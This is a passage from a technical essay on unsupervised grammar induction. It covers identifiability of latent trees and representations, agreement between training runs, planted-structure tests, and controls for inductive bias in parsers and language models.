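Swapping the two vectors changes the result, so the formula distinguishes a phrase from its part. For example, if $a = (1,0,0)$ and $b = (0,1,0)$, then $a \star b$ is $(0,1,0)$ but $b \star a$ is $(0,0,1)$. The rule's score is the match between this result and a learned vector, with one vector for left parts and another for right parts. This scoring method removed 99.94% of the parameters used to score rules in the grammar of Liu and colleagues. On English, the grammar of Yamaki and colleagues reached an F1 of 64.6 when trained for fit alone and 68.1 with the paraphrase objective. It also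 scored best among grammars of this family in five of ten other languages.

Substituting two operations that ignore order lowered F1 by 12 to 14 points when the model was trained for fit, even though the number of parameters stayed the same. A small change in how the model scores rules can therefore matter more than adding thousands of symbols.

### Is an induced grammar a theory?

Portelance and Jasbi argue that models like these can "decidedly" instantiate theories in Chomsky's generative tradition, whereas ordinary language models could do so only in principle. They rely on three levels of adequacy that Chomsky defined in the 1960s. A grammar is observationally adequate if it generates the sentences of a language and nothing ungrammatical. It is descriptively adequate if it also gives each sentence the right structure, or both structures for an ambiguous phrase like "pancakes or bacon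 and eggs". It is explanatorily adequate if it also accounts for why a learner arrives at this grammar rather than another.

Language models reproduce sentences very well, but nobody has a reliable way to extract the grammar they may have learned, so for now Portelance and Jasbi place them at the first level. Grammar induction produces explicit categories and rules. It is what Chomsky in 1957 called a discovery procedure, a method that takes a corpus and returns a grammar. Chomsky thought this goal was too ambitious, and linguists settled for comparing grammars that people had proposed. Portelance and Jasbi think the new models revive it with only two assumptions, a maximum number of categories and the permitted form of the rules.

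The argument does show that an induced grammar is the right kind of object to be a theory, because it can be wrong about a particular phrase in a way that anyone can point to. It may still be an inadequate theory. The three levels of adequacy build on one another, and the compound grammar has trouble with the lowest, since it could not tell grammatical agreement from ungrammatical. Strictly speaking, it excludes no string of words, because its formula gives every rule some probability and so every string has a tree.

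There are also more assumptions than the list suggests. Kim found the results quite sensitive to the design of the network, the number of symbols and the optimization method, and the substitution experiment by Yamaki and colleagues clearly shows the same sensitivity. If the untrained model is the theory, all of these choices are part of the theory.

### How much does a label guarantee?

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth raises a more basic objection in his essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. The mathematics of a textbook causal model with nodes called "season", "rain", "sprinkler" and "wet" would be the same if the names were random strings, or if the nodes stood for sleep and exercise. The names make the model look easy to understand, but someone who wants to know whether a node really represents rain has to check it against the world,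 just as they would a neuron. Wentworth suggests that unlabelled neurons are in one way preferable, because without a label no one is tempted to think the checking is done.

Induced grammars illustrate the point well, because their symbols come out of training with names like NT-17. Kim matched each one to the treebank category it most often coincided with. These are three of the thirty from the compound grammar:

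| Symbol | Closest category | Share of its correct phrases in that category | Share of its phrases that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| NT-17 | noun phrase | 98.2% | 85.4% |
| NT-28 | prepositional phrase | 85.7% | 64.9% |
| NT-05 | verb phrase | 96.6% | 1.2% |

A phrase counts as correct here if the treebank has a phrase made up of the same words. The name "noun phrase" fits NT-17. Nearly 99% of NT-05's phrases are not in the treebank, so calling it "verb phrase" would be the mistake Wentworth describes, even though it looks more reliable than NT-28 in the third column. A simpler formula for the rule probabilities, such as the one Yamaki and colleagues use, doesn't help determine what a symbol stands for either.

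The objection is weaker for the tree itself. If the model groups "bacon and eggs", the group consists of those three words by definition, and a researcher can compare it directly with a treebank. Kim and colleagues evaluated only the shape of the trees to avoid matching labels. With a hidden state, a researcher needs a further experiment to get even the shape. The model's definition also states how the probability of the words depends on the tree, which fixes the tree's role in the model. But that dependence may be weak, as Kim's experiment with the preceding words showed, and the groups may not be what linguists mean by phrases.

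One reply under Wentworth's essay accepts the point but considers the title too strong. It argues that a model with 5 unlabelled quantities is clearly easier to interpret than one with 5,000 for the same problem, but that a model with a trillion is no easier than one with a quadrillion. Another reply adds that a probabilistic model can stay small only if people already understand the process well or the data are too noisy to support anything richer. By this reasoning, the grammars have become harder to interpret as they have improved, because they have grown from 30 nonterminals, which Kim could print in a table, to 4,096, which nobody is likely to read through.

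### Rules that a linguist can read

*Synthesizing theories of human language with Bayesian program induction* (Ellis, Albright and colleagues, 2022) presents a more readable model of how languages build word forms out of sounds. The English plural ending, for example, sounds like "s" in "cats" and like "z" in "dogs". An economical account stores one ending, "z", and adds a rule that it becomes "s" after a voiceless consonant such as "t". The stored forms and the rules are the latent variables. A program searches for a combination of them that reproduces the observed words, and a Bayesian prior favours short rules.

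They applied the method to 70 data sets from 58 languages, mostly taken from linguistics textbooks. The rules it found were sometimes close to those linguists had proposed. By analysing all the data sets together, the system also produced a readable summary of which kinds of rule tend to recur across languages.

Such a rule needs much less interpretation than NT-17. "Voiceless" is a property of sounds in the data, so its meaning doesn't depend on what the program learned. A linguist can apply the rule by hand to a new word and see whether speakers agree. Learning this kind of rule also takes very little data, sometimes only a few examples.

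The learned rules are readable because Ellis and colleagues supplied the vocabulary, including the sound properties and the notation for rules. The system could choose among rules that linguists know how to write, but could not discover that language needs a different kind of rule. Its coverage is also narrow. Textbook exercises are small and tidy, and textbook writers choose them because a rule solves them, so success on them is weak evidence that word forms in general follow such rules. By contrast, Kim's grammars had to assign some structure to every sentence in a newspaper corpus, despite the trouble with their symbols.

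## Testing whether the data determine the structure

A latent variable makes it easy to read a hypothesis off a fitted model. But if a different structure would have fitted the same text equally well, the likelihood ratio between the two structures is 1, so finding one of them is not evidence for it. Mathematicians have worked out whether this can happen for some models. For the rest, a researcher can retrain the model to see whether it learns the same structure, or test whether it recovers a known structure from artificial data.

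### Two grammars for four sentences

Suppose a corpus contains only "today she sings", "today they sing", "often she sings" and "often they sing", all equally common. The verb always agrees with the pronoun, while the adverb varies independently of both. One grammar groups the last two words into a phrase, and another groups the first two.

| Grammar | Rules | Probability of each sentence |
|---|---|---|
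| Groups "she sings" | Sentence → adverb, P. P → "she sings" (1/2) or "they sing" (1/2) | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| Groups "today she", with one phrase symbol | Sentence → Q, verb. Q → adverb, pronoun | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 |
| Groups "today she", with two phrase symbols | Sentence → Q1 "sings" (1/2) or Q2 "sing" (1/2). Q1 → adverb, "she". Q2 → adverb, "they" | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |

The rival grammar has only one phrase symbol, so its choice of verb cannot depend on the pronoun inside the phrase. Half of its probability goes to strings like "today she sing", and no other rule probabilities would fit better. Each real sentence is twice as probable under the grammar that groups "she sings", so ten sentences favour that grammar by $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1.

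A second phrase symbol lets the rival grammar record which pronoun the phrase contains. It then also gives each sentence a probability of 1/4, so the same sentences no longer favor either grammar. A second symbol would not help the other grammar, because 1/4 is already the best possible. The 1,024 to 1 ratio therefore depended on the researcher limiting the model to one phrase symbol.

Text can favour one structure over another only under such restrictions. If the corpus had 1,000 matching pairs of words instead of two, the rival would need 1,000 phrase symbols to fit it equally well. The corpus would then be strong evidence for the phrase "she sings" if a researcher allowed 30 symbols, as Kim did, but no evidence if they allowed 4,096, as Liu and colleagues did.

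A Bayesian can still prefer the grammar with fewer symbols. If the prior makes an extra symbol ten times less credible, the odds are 10 to 1 for "she sings". But the odds are the same before the first sentence as after a million, so the preference comes entirely from the prior.

### Which grammars unlimited text would settle

Structure is identifiable if unlimited data would fix it uniquely, given the model's assumptions. Hsu, Kakade and Liang (2012), in *Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees*, give a definition for the parameters of a grammar. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that generated the text, and let $\mu(\theta)$ be the statistics a learner could measure with unlimited text, such as how often each pair of words occurs. The parameter values that no learner could tell apart from $\theta_0$ are

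$$S(\theta_0) = \{\theta : \mu(\theta) = \mu(\theta_0)\}$$

The model is identifiable if this set is finite for almost every $\theta_0$. Requiring a single member would be too strict, because the $k$ symbols can be renamed in $k!$ ways without changing anything observable.

One of their examples of a model that fails this test matters for any claim about heads. The model picks a head word and a dependent, then puts the dependent to the left or right with equal probability. The probability of the two-word sentence "dogs bark" is

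$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(\text{head } bark, \text{ dependent } dogs) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(\text{head } dogs, \text{ dependent } bark)$$

Suppose these two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. The sentence then has probability 0.3, and the posterior probability that "bark" is the head is 83%. Swapping the two numbers leaves the sentence's probability at 0.3 but makes 83% the posterior probability that "dogs" is the head. The sentence's probability depends only on the sum of the two numbers, so no quantity of two-word sentences could show which word is the head.

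To check larger models, Hsu and colleagues choose random parameter values and calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect each measurable statistic. If some combination of small changes leaves every statistic unchanged, infinitely many parameter values fit equally well. Comparing the number of parameters with the number of statistics is not enough, because some statistics may be redundant.

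The simple dependency models were identifiable once sentences had at least three words. The ordinary probabilistic context-free grammar was not identifiable from sentences of three, four or five words, even when the learner had the exact probability of every sentence. Hsu and colleagues believe this is true at every length. But the grammar became identifiable, given long enough sentences and rich enough statistics, when they assumed that the two parts of a phrase are independent once the phrase's symbol is known. Liu and colleagues later made the same assumption for speed, so it may have helped their grammar in ways beyond reducing memory use.

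I would not rely too heavily on that result. The checks covered vocabularies of at most eight words and sentences of one length at a time, and they assumed that every tree shape is equally likely whatever the symbols. A real grammar is trained on sentences of many lengths and learns which shapes are likely.

Rule probabilities can also be open while the trees are settled, if all the equally good values lead to the same trees. Park and Kim (2024), in *Structural Optimization Ambiguity and Simplicity Bias in Unsupervised Neural Grammar Induction*, prove that in one case the trees themselves are open. They assume that the grammar has only one category of word, $T$. Suppose it has one phrase symbol, $N$, with these rules:

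| Rule | Left-branching grammar | Right-branching grammar |
|---|---|---|
| $N \to N\,T$ | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| $N \to T\,N$ | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| $N \to T\,T$ | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both grammars give a three-word sentence a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.21, leaving aside the word probabilities, which are the same in both. The grammars also agree at every other length, because only the sum of the first two rules' probabilities matters. But for the three-word sentence, one grammar gives the left-branching tree a posterior probability of 86%, while the other gives 86% to the right-branching tree.

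Real grammars have many word categories, and Park and Kim have experiments but no proof for such grammars. They trained a grammar with 4,500 phrase symbols 32 times, each from a different random start, and found almost no correlation between fit and F1. They also found that F1 varied more between runs when the grammar had more symbols, as one would expect from the "today she" grammar.

### What is fixed in a vector

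The same problem affects vectors. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) studies models that describe each image by a short vector. Researchers hoped these vectors would be disentangled, meaning that each number would track one factor, such as an object's colour or position. The paper proves that no method can guarantee this from the images alone.

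The easiest case to follow is a vector of two independent numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each from a standard normal distribution. Define two new numbers:

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new numbers $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ are also independent and standard normal. A model that draws images from them can undo the mixing in its first step and then produce the same images with the same probabilities. If $z_1$ encoded colour and $z_2$ encoded position, each new number mixes the two. The theorem extends this to any distribution in which the numbers are independent, and it puts no limit on the function that turns vectors into data. The compound grammar's sentence vector also comes from a normal distribution, so likelihood alone cannot show that its twelfth number, for example, encodes formality. Kim's finding that sentences with nearby vectors share a topic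 is safer, because rotation doesn't change distances.

Disentanglement could still work in practice despite the theorem, since a real model can be biased towards some solutions and real data may happen to suit that bias. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets, using 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without the true factors.

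Large language models are on somewhat firmer ground. Their last step gives the next token $y$ after the context $x$ the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)^\top g(y'))}$$

where $f(x)$ is the last hidden state and $g(y)$ is a vector for the token. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from a known theorem about this formula. If two models give exactly the same probabilities to every token in every context, then the last hidden states of one are an invertible linear function of the other's. The theorem also assumes diversity, which means that the vectors spread over every dimension of their space. This is easy to satisfy with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

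Under those conditions, if a linear formula can extract some information from one model's last hidden state, a linear formula can also extract it from the other's. Individual numbers and distances may differ between the two models, since the linear function may stretch some directions and shrink others.

No two trained models match exactly, however, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly matching predictions do not guarantee that a linear function relates the models' representations. A vocabulary of four tokens shows how their construction works. In one model, the vectors for tokens a, b, c and d point north, east, south and west, and the hidden state for each context points towards the token that comes next. In another model, b and c swap directions, as do the hidden states for their contexts. If the token vectors have length 10 and the hidden states length 1, both models give the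 right token a probability of about 0.9999. Lengthening the token vectors brings the two models' predictions as close together as we like. But a and c are opposite each other in one model and at right angles in the other, so no linear function can turn one arrangement into the other.

These models give almost all the probability to a single next token every time, which language models rarely do, so the proof shows that similar vectors aren't guaranteed but not how often real models differ. In the paper's experiments, image classifiers with similar accuracy sometimes had quite dissimilar vectors, while wider networks had more similar ones in tests on synthetic data. Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter measure of closeness that limits how far the vectors can differ. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) pursues the same aim using the scores from which a model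 computes its probabilities, and it also covers only the last layer.

Much of the research on syntax looks at earlier layers. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, prove a result for those. If two trained networks compute the same outputs, their hidden states at an earlier layer match after a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

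$$\epsilon = c_D \sqrt{2L + L^2}\;\Delta$$

Here the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$, and $c_D$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the model. If the later layers change distances by 1%, the square root is 0.14, and if they change them by 10%, it is 0.46. The theorem also assumes perfect training on unlimited data, and Nelson and colleagues admit that the condition on distances is hard to test.

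Their paper distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A representation is statistically identifiable if every training run arrives at the same one, up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the process that generated the data. Their proof of the structural property covers networks that compress their input and reconstruct it perfectly, and it also assumes that the process behind the data nearly preserves distances. It is hard to say what preserving distances would mean for the way people produce sentences. For language, then, the theorems offer some reason to expect similar networks to learn similar representations, but very little reason to expect those representations to match the process that generates sentences.

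### Training the same model again

Agreement between runs is easy to measure. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017) measured it in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* for two networks that choose a tree for each sentence and use it to combine the words' vectors. Neither network was trained on parse trees. Both learned to predict whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The main data set, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs.

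Earlier experiments had found that networks of this kind could do better than networks using a conventional parser's trees. Perhaps the networks had learned a better grammar of English than the treebank's. Williams and colleagues reasoned that, if so, separate training runs should produce roughly the same grammar, so they trained each network five times.

| Network | Accuracy on MultiNLI (best run) | Agreement between runs (F1) | Average F1 against the Penn Treebank |
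|---|---|---|---|
| ST-Gumbel, learns its own trees | 69.5% | 49.9 | 19.0 |
| RL-SPINN, learns its own trees | 67.3% | 92.7 | 13.2 |
| SPINN-NC, learns to imitate a parser's trees | 68.1% | 73.2 | 54.3 |
| A similar network given random trees | 68.0% | 32.6 | 21.3 |
| LSTM, no trees | 69.1% | none | none |

ST-Gumbel, which repeatedly merges the best-scoring pair of neighbours, was the most accurate model, just ahead of the LSTM. It combines words in the same way as SPINN-NC, so its trees apparently helped. But the trees from its different runs had an agreement score of only 49.9, closer to the score for random trees than to the scores for networks that had learned from a parser, and they matched the Penn Treebank slightly worse than chance. ST-Gumbel's advantage therefore did not come from a particular grammar of English.

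The learned trees may have differed between runs because the task could hardly determine which tree to choose. A network that used random trees still scored 68.0%, so choosing one tree over another could add little accuracy. Williams and colleagues varied some settings between runs, such as the learning rate, as well as the random starting values. This makes the test harsher than changing the starting values alone, but a discovery about English should still hold when the learning rate changes.

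The other network, RL-SPINN, had much higher agreement between runs, at 92.7, and at 98.5 in a version without a component that gave each word information about its neighbours. Its trees nearly always branched left, scoring 95.0 and 99.1 in the two versions against purely left-branching trees. RL-SPINN reads a sentence from left to right and decides at each step whether to merge the last two items, so it can produce left-branching trees by merging whenever possible, whatever the words are. A single parameter is enough to learn this strategy. The runs agreed because the strategy was easy to find, so the trees are not evidence about the structure of English.

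Even ST-Gumbel produced some patterns consistently. In all runs of the main version, it tended to merge the first two words of the sentence, doing so 77.4% of the time, against 50% for random trees. This makes sense for "the cat", but it also produced phrases like "Kings frequently". It joined a negation to the next word about 67% of the time, twice the random rate, including in "not at". A researcher who looked only for patterns that recur across runs would have counted both as discoveries.

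Instability therefore counts against a finding, but a stable finding may still face other objections. A report of an agreement score should also give how much random trees agree with each other and how closely the learned trees match trivial ones, such as trees that always branch left or right. Without the comparison to trivial trees, RL-SPINN would have looked like the successful model in the experiment.

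Papers on grammar induction more often report how much F1 against the treebank varies between runs. This can hide disagreement, because two runs can make the same number of mistakes in different places. Park and Kim measured the overlap directly for three kinds of unsupervised parser. The phrases shared by two runs of the same kind made up only 38% to 56% of all the phrases that either run found. For pairs of different kinds, the share was 33% to 39%. Some of the agreement within a kind seems to come from the parser's design, though the figures varied a good deal.

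The later paper by Park and Kim shows that stability can come from outside the data. When they guided their redesigned grammar with trees from earlier parsers, the standard deviation of its F1 fell from 5.2 to 0.3. The guided runs all received the same guidance, so their agreement is not independent confirmation of the trees.

### Why runs disagree

Models can learn different structures even when the data determine the structure. Hsu and colleagues list four ways that learning without labelled examples can fail, and each tends to leave different signs.

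| Cause | Sign | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| The structure is not identifiable | Runs with different structures fit equally well, however large the corpus | A justified restriction on the model, or another kind of data |
| The search stopped too early or in the wrong place | Runs differ in fit, and better starting values lead to a better fit | More starts, or better ones |
| There is too little text | The structure changes when the model learns from another sample of the same size | More text |
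| The model's assumptions are wrong | Training from the correct trees improves the fit but makes the trees worse | A different model |

The experiments in Smith (2006), in *Novel Estimation Methods for Unsupervised Discovery of Latent Structure in Natural Language*, show how hard it can be to tell these apart. Smith trained Klein and Manning's model of links between words on 5,301 newspaper sentences of up to ten words, with each word replaced by its part of speech. The training method was expectation-maximization, which can stop at a local peak. These are the results from three hand-designed starting points:

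| Start | Cross-entropy after training (bits per sentence) | Correct links, with direction | Correct links, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trees equally likely | 26.07 | 22.7% | 58.8% |
| Mild preference for short links | 26.07 | 22.8% | 58.9% |
| Klein and Manning's preference for short links | 25.16 | 41.7% | 62.1% |
| No training: attach every word to its right-hand neighbour | | 39.5% | 62.1% |

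Lower cross-entropy means a better fit. The difference of 0.91 bits makes each sentence about 1.9 times as probable on average. The first two starts had therefore led to inferior peaks, and their trees reflect a poor search rather than what the text supports. Two starting points based on nearly the same preference for short links also led to very different results.

Fit was a good guide to the correct structure among these three starts, but a poor one during training. From the first start, training improved the cross-entropy from 30.60 to 26.07, so the model predicted sentences better, but the share of correct directed links (which word governs which) fell from 31.0% to 22.7%.

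Smith then trained the model from 100 random starts. The runs reached similar likelihoods but varied widely in accuracy, and the correlation between the two was 0.40 (0.23 if direction is ignored). Using hand-annotated trees to choose among the runs gave an accuracy of 63.4%. Choosing by likelihood gave much lower accuracy, and adding more starts did not reliably improve the choice. The 63.4% result shows that the model can represent fairly good trees, but not that anyone could have found them from the text alone.

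Similar fit per sentence across the 100 runs does not show that the trees are unidentifiable, because small differences add up over the whole text. An advantage of 0.05 bits per sentence would come to about 265 bits over Smith's training text, a likelihood ratio of roughly $10^{80}$. By the law of likelihood, the best-fitting run might well have had decisively more support than any other and still had worse trees than some of them. That would suggest that the model's assumptions were wrong. Kim had the same problem when a more flexible grammar fitted much better but found worse trees.

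*Depth-bounding is effective* (2018) seems more optimistic about likelihood. It reports a significant positive correlation of 0.39 between likelihood and accuracy for another grammar learner, and recommends using likelihood for a first, rough choice between runs. That correlation is nearly the same as the 0.40 Smith considered damning. At either value, likelihood accounts for only about 15% of the variation in accuracy, though that may be enough to discard the worst runs. *Left-corner Methods for Syntactic Modeling with Universal Structural Constraints* (2016) describes a successful method of this kind, which runs a few rounds of training from thousands of random starts and keeps the grammar with the highest likelihood.

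Information about meaning can help to choose between runs that the sentences alone leave practically tied. Across the same eight runs, the paraphrase score of Chen and colleagues had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.93 (depending on the grammar) with the accuracy of a sentence's tree, while likelihood had almost none.

### Planting the answer

Restarts cannot show whether a model is right, because nobody knows for certain what structure the text contains. A researcher can get around this by generating text from a known grammar and checking whether the model recovers it. To test a claim about English, the procedure would be:

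1. Write an artificial grammar that has the property in question, and a matching one that lacks it.
2. Generate a corpus from each, with about as many sentences and words as the real one.
3. Fit the model to both, with the same settings and number of restarts as for English.
4. Count how often the analysis reports the property in each language.

The counts can replace guesses in the likelihood ratio. Suppose the neural grammar's attention weights are peaked in 18 of 20 runs on a language with phrase heads, and in 16 of 20 runs on a language without them. The ratio is 1.125, so peaked weights in English would be almost no evidence that English has phrase heads. If only 2 of the 20 runs on the language without phrase heads had peaked weights, the ratio would be 9.

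*ListOps* (Nangia and Bowman, 2018) used planted structure to find out whether the two tree-learning networks had failed on English because the task did not require good trees or because the networks could not learn them. Its data consist of nested arithmetic such as [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ]. The inner list gives 4, so the answer is the largest of 2, 9, 4 and 0, which is 9. The task is easy for a network that can identify where each list begins and ends, but otherwise the network has to keep track of many unfinished lists at once.

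Nangia and Bowman first checked that the task worked as intended. A network that received the true trees got 98.7% of the answers right, while an LSTM never did better than 74.4%, even when it was much larger. The tree-learning networks, RL-SPINN and ST-Gumbel, did worse than the LSTM, at 64.8% and 61.0%. Good trees would have raised their scores substantially, so their low scores mean they failed to learn them.

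Across four restarts, RL-SPINN matched the true trees with F1 scores from 18.5 to 71.1. The average was 39.8, slightly below the 41.6 that trees always branching left would score. If Nangia and Bowman had reported only the best run, it would have looked like substantial success. The trees from different runs matched each other with an F1 of 30.8, compared with 30.1 for random trees.

A year later, *Ordered Memory* (2019) reported a network that got 99.9% of ListOps answers right and matched the true trees perfectly, in all three runs. The data therefore contained enough information to find the trees. One learner's failure to recover planted structure doesn't show that the data are insufficient, because a better learner may succeed.

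Kemal and Lieck show how misleading a single run can be, even when a method works. They trained four groups of 24 networks on sentences from an artificial grammar, changing only the random seed within each group. The share of unseen sentences that received a valid parse ranged from 0.01 to 1.00, with group medians between 0.24 and 0.55. Changing the batch size, learning rate and other settings did not remove this sensitivity to the seed.

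Planted values can also test a researcher's measure separately from the model it is applied to. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) splits the hidden states for words into several components, including an interaction. It tested this method on 252,000 sets of artificial vectors with known components, without training any network. When the vectors contained no interaction, the method still reported one in 5% of runs. When the interaction's true share was 3%, the method detected it in every run, with a median estimate of 3.2%. A reported interaction of 3% is therefore credible, at least for vectors like the artificial ones.

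Success on planted data doesn't show that the real data are similar enough for the result to carry over. ListOps marks the start and end of every list with a visible symbol, and its answers depend on getting the lists right. English marks few of its phrase boundaries, and a network can do well on many tasks without finding them. Artificial sentences also usually follow the independence assumptions of the grammar that generated them, while English violates them. A researcher can make the test more demanding by planting such violations, for example by making each verb occur more often with certain objects, and checking whether the model still recovers the phrases.

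## Separating what the data taught from what was built in

RL-SPINN produced similar trees across runs because it nearly always branched left. This was easy to notice because English mostly branches right. A network that always branched right would have been just as stable, and its trees would have scored 39.5 against the Penn Treebank, about twice the score of random trees. The score alone would not show that the network had learned nothing from the text.

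An inductive bias is whatever makes a model prefer some generalizations to others before it sees any data. Such a bias, rather than the data, could explain any structure the model seems to have learned, even structure that is stable and matches linguists' trees. The bias may come from the network's design or from the procedure that extracts trees from it. Researchers can also introduce bias by consulting the correct trees when they choose settings.

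### English trees from arbitrary numbers

Ordinary language models don't output trees, so researchers need a procedure to extract them. Shen and colleagues introduced a popular one in 2018. It starts from a score for each word, such as how much of its memory the network discards when it reads that word. The procedure cuts the sentence just before the highest-scoring word, then repeats this on each piece. If the highest-scoring word comes first in its piece, the procedure cuts just after it instead.

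Suppose each word's score is its number of letters. The words in "She chased the mouse" then score 3, 6, 3 and 5. The first cut comes before "chased" and leaves "she" and "chased the mouse". "Chased" still has the highest score in its piece, where it now comes first, so the procedure separates it and leaves "the mouse" as a phrase. The result is the textbook tree, although word length has nothing to do with syntax.

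Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, showed that the procedure favours right-branching trees whatever the scores mean. The word that triggers a cut ends up at the front of the right-hand piece and comes off next, which is how a right-branching tree grows. For a four-word sentence with random scores, the rule gives these probabilities:

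| Tree | With random scores | If all trees were equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| she (chased (the mouse)) | 5/12 | 1/5 |
| (she chased) (the mouse) | 3/12 | 1/5 |
| (she (chased the)) mouse | 2/12 | 1/5 |
| she ((chased the) mouse) | 1/12 | 1/5 |
| ((she chased) the) mouse | 1/12 | 1/5 |

"Chased the mouse" is a phrase in the first and fourth trees, so random scores produce the verb phrase half the time. The bias doesn't help with every sentence. The words of "the hungry cat meows" also have 3, 6, 3 and 5 letters, so that sentence gets a tree of the same shape, which wrongly makes "cat meows" a phrase.

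The procedure cannot produce some trees. In "some trees grow branches leftwards", the correct first cut comes before "grow", so "grow" must have the highest score. The procedure then splits off "grow" by itself, so "grow branches" can never be a phrase. It can produce 13 of the 14 possible trees for five words, and the share shrinks as sentences get longer.

On the full Penn Treebank test set, the original procedure, which cuts before the highest-scoring word, gave an average F1 of 19.9 with random scores. Its mirror image, which cuts after that word, gave 16.8, and trees drawn with equal probability gave 18.3. These differences are small, but the direction of the bias mattered much more with scores from a trained network. With an ordinary LSTM, the original procedure reached 47.0 and the mirror image only 33.8. Some of that gap may be legitimate, because cutting before the word is the right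 way to read the scores if the network discards old information when a new phrase begins.

The LSTM's score of 47.0 also nearly matched the 47.7 of Ordered Neurons, the language model with tree-like gates. A researcher who had tested only Ordered Neurons might have attributed its score to the gates.

### Tuning on the correct trees

Researchers call a parser unsupervised if it trains on text without hand-drawn trees. Many still use such trees to choose the parser's settings or to decide when to stop training. In *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020) measured how much this helps. They tuned four parsers without trees, using measures such as perplexity, and then with 15, 55 or 1,700 trees. For comparison, they gave the same trees to an ordinary supervised parser.

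| Parser | F1 with no trees | With 15 trees | With 1,700 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered Neurons | 39.0 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| PRPN, a language model that also learns where to split sentences | 42.4 | 44.6 | 44.9 |
| DIORA, which learns phrase vectors by reconstructing words | 46.6 | 47.7 | 48.0 |
| Compound grammar | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| Supervised parser | | 42.1 | 81.2 |
| Supervised parser with artificial extra data and self-training | | 53.4 | 85.1 |

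Fifteen correct trees raised the score of Ordered Neurons by 12.5 points, and the next 1,685 added only half a point. So few trees can make such a difference because a single setting, such as which layer the trees are taken from, may matter a great deal. In the scores that Dyer and colleagues reproduce, trees from the network's three layers scored 20.0, 47.7 and 36.6. Someone with 15 correct trees could probably tell which layer to use. The match with linguists' trees would then be partly a result of the researcher's choice.

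The supervised parser shows how much information the tuning trees contain. With 15 trees and the two additional techniques, it beat all four unsupervised parsers. Shi and colleagues add that the unsupervised trees may still be reasonable but clash with the treebank's conventions.

A choice can also give a model linguistic information even if no one consults a parse tree. The compound grammar scored 39.2 in Shi and colleagues' experiment, far below the average of 55.2 that Kim and colleagues reported. The only major difference between the experiments was the vocabulary. Kim and colleagues kept the 10,000 most frequent words and replaced all others with a single token, whereas Shi and colleagues kept about 35,000 words. Nearly 80% of the rarer words in the text are nouns or adjectives, so replacing them with one token may give the grammar a rough word class that it did not have to learn.

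Shi and colleagues recommend either tuning without any trees or using as few as possible and reporting the results of a supervised parser trained on the same trees. The first option gives cleaner evidence about language, but it may lead to bad settings because how well a model fits its data is a poor guide to whether its trees are good. A third option is to tune on one language and test on others.

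### The same settings in other languages

Zhao and Titov (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Compound PCFGs*, did this with the compound grammar. They took the best settings for English and trained the grammar on nine other languages. Yamaki and colleagues later did the same with their own grammar and added Japanese, which mostly branches left. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Language | Always left | Always right | Compound grammar | Yamaki and colleagues' grammar |
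|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 5.7 | 26.4 | 40.5 | 50.9 |
| German | 10.0 | 14.7 | 37.3 | 49.0 |
| Korean | 18.5 | 19.2 | 27.7 | 37.3 |
| Polish | 10.9 | 34.2 | 32.4 | 47.2 |
| Swedish | 8.4 | 30.4 | 23.7 | 44.6 |
| Japanese | 29.4 | 9.8 | 29.9 | 59.5 |

The compound grammar did worse than always branching right in Polish and Swedish. Yamaki and colleagues ran it in Japanese, where it barely beat always branching left. These results are averages, and scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 14.3 in Swedish and 23.1 in Japanese. Zhao and Titov suspect that rich word endings make Polish and Swedish harder for a grammar that treats every word form as a separate symbol.

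In English, always branching right recovers 71.5% of verb phrases, while the compound grammar recovers only 40.7%. This is evidence against the explanation that the grammar's score comes from a right-branching bias, since such a bias would have led to more verb phrases being found.

The newer grammar's results are much harder to attribute to a built-in preference for one branching direction. With the same settings, it scored far above the right-branching baseline in English and the left-branching baseline in Japanese, where its standard deviation was only 0.3. Such a preference would have helped in one language and hurt in the other.

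Such a result was not guaranteed. *An Empirical Comparison of Unsupervised Constituency Parsing Methods* (2020) standardized the experimental settings for English and Japanese and found that the newest parsers of the time had no clear advantage over ones a decade older.

### Controls and what they exclude

Each of these controls is aimed at a different rival explanation.

| Control | Rival explanation it can exclude |
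|---|---|
| Compare the trees with random trees | The match is no better than chance |
| Compare them with trees that always branch right, and always left | A fixed direction accounts for the match |
| Give the extraction procedure random scores | The procedure produces the trees by itself |
| Extract trees from an untrained network | The network's design produces them without learning |
| Train on text with the words of each sentence shuffled | Knowing which words are frequent or occur together is enough |
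| Train on a language that branches the other way | The model or procedure has a built-in direction |
| Remove one built-in bias and retrain | Another component deserves the credit |

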